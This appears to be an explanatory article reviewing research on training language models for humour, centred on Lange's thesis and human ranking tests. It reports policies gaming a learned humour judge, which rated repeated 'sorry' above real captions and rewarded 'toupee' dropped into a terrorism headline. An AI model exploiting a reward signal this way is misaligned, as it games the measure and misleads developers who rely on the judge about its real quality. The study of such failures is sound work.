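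The same set-up easily raised a simple test reward for longer captions, so the training code was not at fault. PPO and DPO did not raise the judge's humour scores either. Lange then added repeated words and other nonsense, each labelled with a humour score of zero, to the judge's training data. The judge learned to recognise these examples almost perfectly, but it still scored "sorry" repeated 44 times above natural captions. Its accuracy on pairs of human captions fell from 81% to 62% during that training, so Lange abandoned the fix.

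For the human test, 46 people each ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons, giving 920 rankings. One caption came from the fine-tuned model, one from the model after GRPO, and one from the top tenth of human entries.

| Source of caption | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.4% | 12.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 18.9% | 41.9% |
| Model after GRPO | 14.7% | 45.4% |

People preferred the fine-tuned model's caption to the GRPO model's in 51.8% of rankings, which is indistinguishable from an even split. This fits the finding that GRPO at the low learning rate hardly changed the policy. No run produced a policy that had moved further without collapsing, so the rankings don't show what people would think of one.

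The judge, by contrast, preferred the GRPO model's captions to human ones about 60% of the time. The two results aren't exactly comparable, because the judge's test used a general sample of human captions and the participants' test used only highly rated ones. Even so, a developer relying on the judge would have concluded that the model was funnier than the contest's entrants.

### A surprise that makes no sense

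Lange's judges often rewarded surprise without recognising whether it made sense. Many theories hold that a joke presents something incongruous, then lets the audience find an interpretation that resolves it. A second, separately trained judge rated news headlines with one word replaced. It gave 2.94 out of 3 to a headline about Puerto Rican migration shaping "tree politics" (originally "Florida politics"), which people rated 0.4. In another headline, Donald Trump presses a red button and a butler brings him a comb (originally a Coke). People gave this 2.6, presumably because they knew the many jokes about Trump's hair, but the judge gave it 0.23.

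These examples aren't typical verdicts, because they come from the largest errors of a judge that was correct on only 57% of new pairs. But the policies made a related mistake. They learned that "toupee" was a funny replacement word and put it in a headline about German police preventing a terrorist attack. The judge gave the edited headline a high score.

Lange concludes that a reward for humour needs cultural knowledge and reasoning about why something is funny, which ratings of captions alone do not supply. This conclusion matches the critics' view that labels cannot replace missing knowledge. But the judges were small, and Lange trained only the caption judge's scoring head on the ratings, leaving its BLIP-2 network frozen. A larger judge that could reason before scoring might recognise the joke about Trump's comb without extra labels, so the thesis doesn't establish a limit on language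 models in general.

### Whether preference training makes models less funny

A rival explanation is that preference training suppresses humour that models already have. Some people who have used base models argue that GPT-3 was good at satire before such training, and that later chat models became cautious and relied on memorised jokes. This is plausible, since raters who reward polite, safe answers would discourage much of what makes satire work. Larson cites a 2023 study by Jentzsch and Kersting in which more than 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were repeats of the same 25.

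The study doesn't compare its repetition figure with one from a matching base model, so it doesn't show that preference training caused the repetition. The way people ask may also matter, since some users report that chat models produce fresher jokes when the conversation is already comic than when someone asks for a joke. If they are right, preference training has made the ability to produce fresh jokes harder to draw out but hasn't removed it.

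Preference training can also make humorous writing more varied. Zhang and colleagues measured how much captions for the same cartoon differed in meaning. Mistral scored 0.53 before caption training, 0.60 after PPO and 0.71 after DPO, compared with about 0.75 for human captions. Their Mistral model had already gone through instruction training, so the comparison doesn't measure any variety lost in that earlier stage. The results suggest that the effect of preference training depends on the preferences used.

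Suppression could explain why Qwen's first jokes were stale, but not why GPT-4.1's scores rose as the jokes became less coherent. Preference training could explain the rising scores only if it also damaged a model's ability to judge humour. Some LessWrong commenters suspected that this had happened to GPT-4.1 and thought a base model might do better. Researchers could test this by having the same model write and judge jokes before and after preference training, and asking people to rate the jokes without knowing which version wrote or chose them.

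Another proposed cause arises before preference training. Language models process tokens, not sounds, so a pun that depends on pronunciation may resemble a set-up followed by a random punchline. A model trained on many such jokes might learn that random punchlines make jokes funny. Switching to another model family wouldn't fix this, because nearly all language models process tokens. The idea would also fit GPT-4.1's high scores for disconnected absurdities. But it came from observing GPT-3, and recent models explain wordplay much better. Even Lange's small policy produced a few puns, such as a tailor telling a knight in armour that he is "a little rusty".
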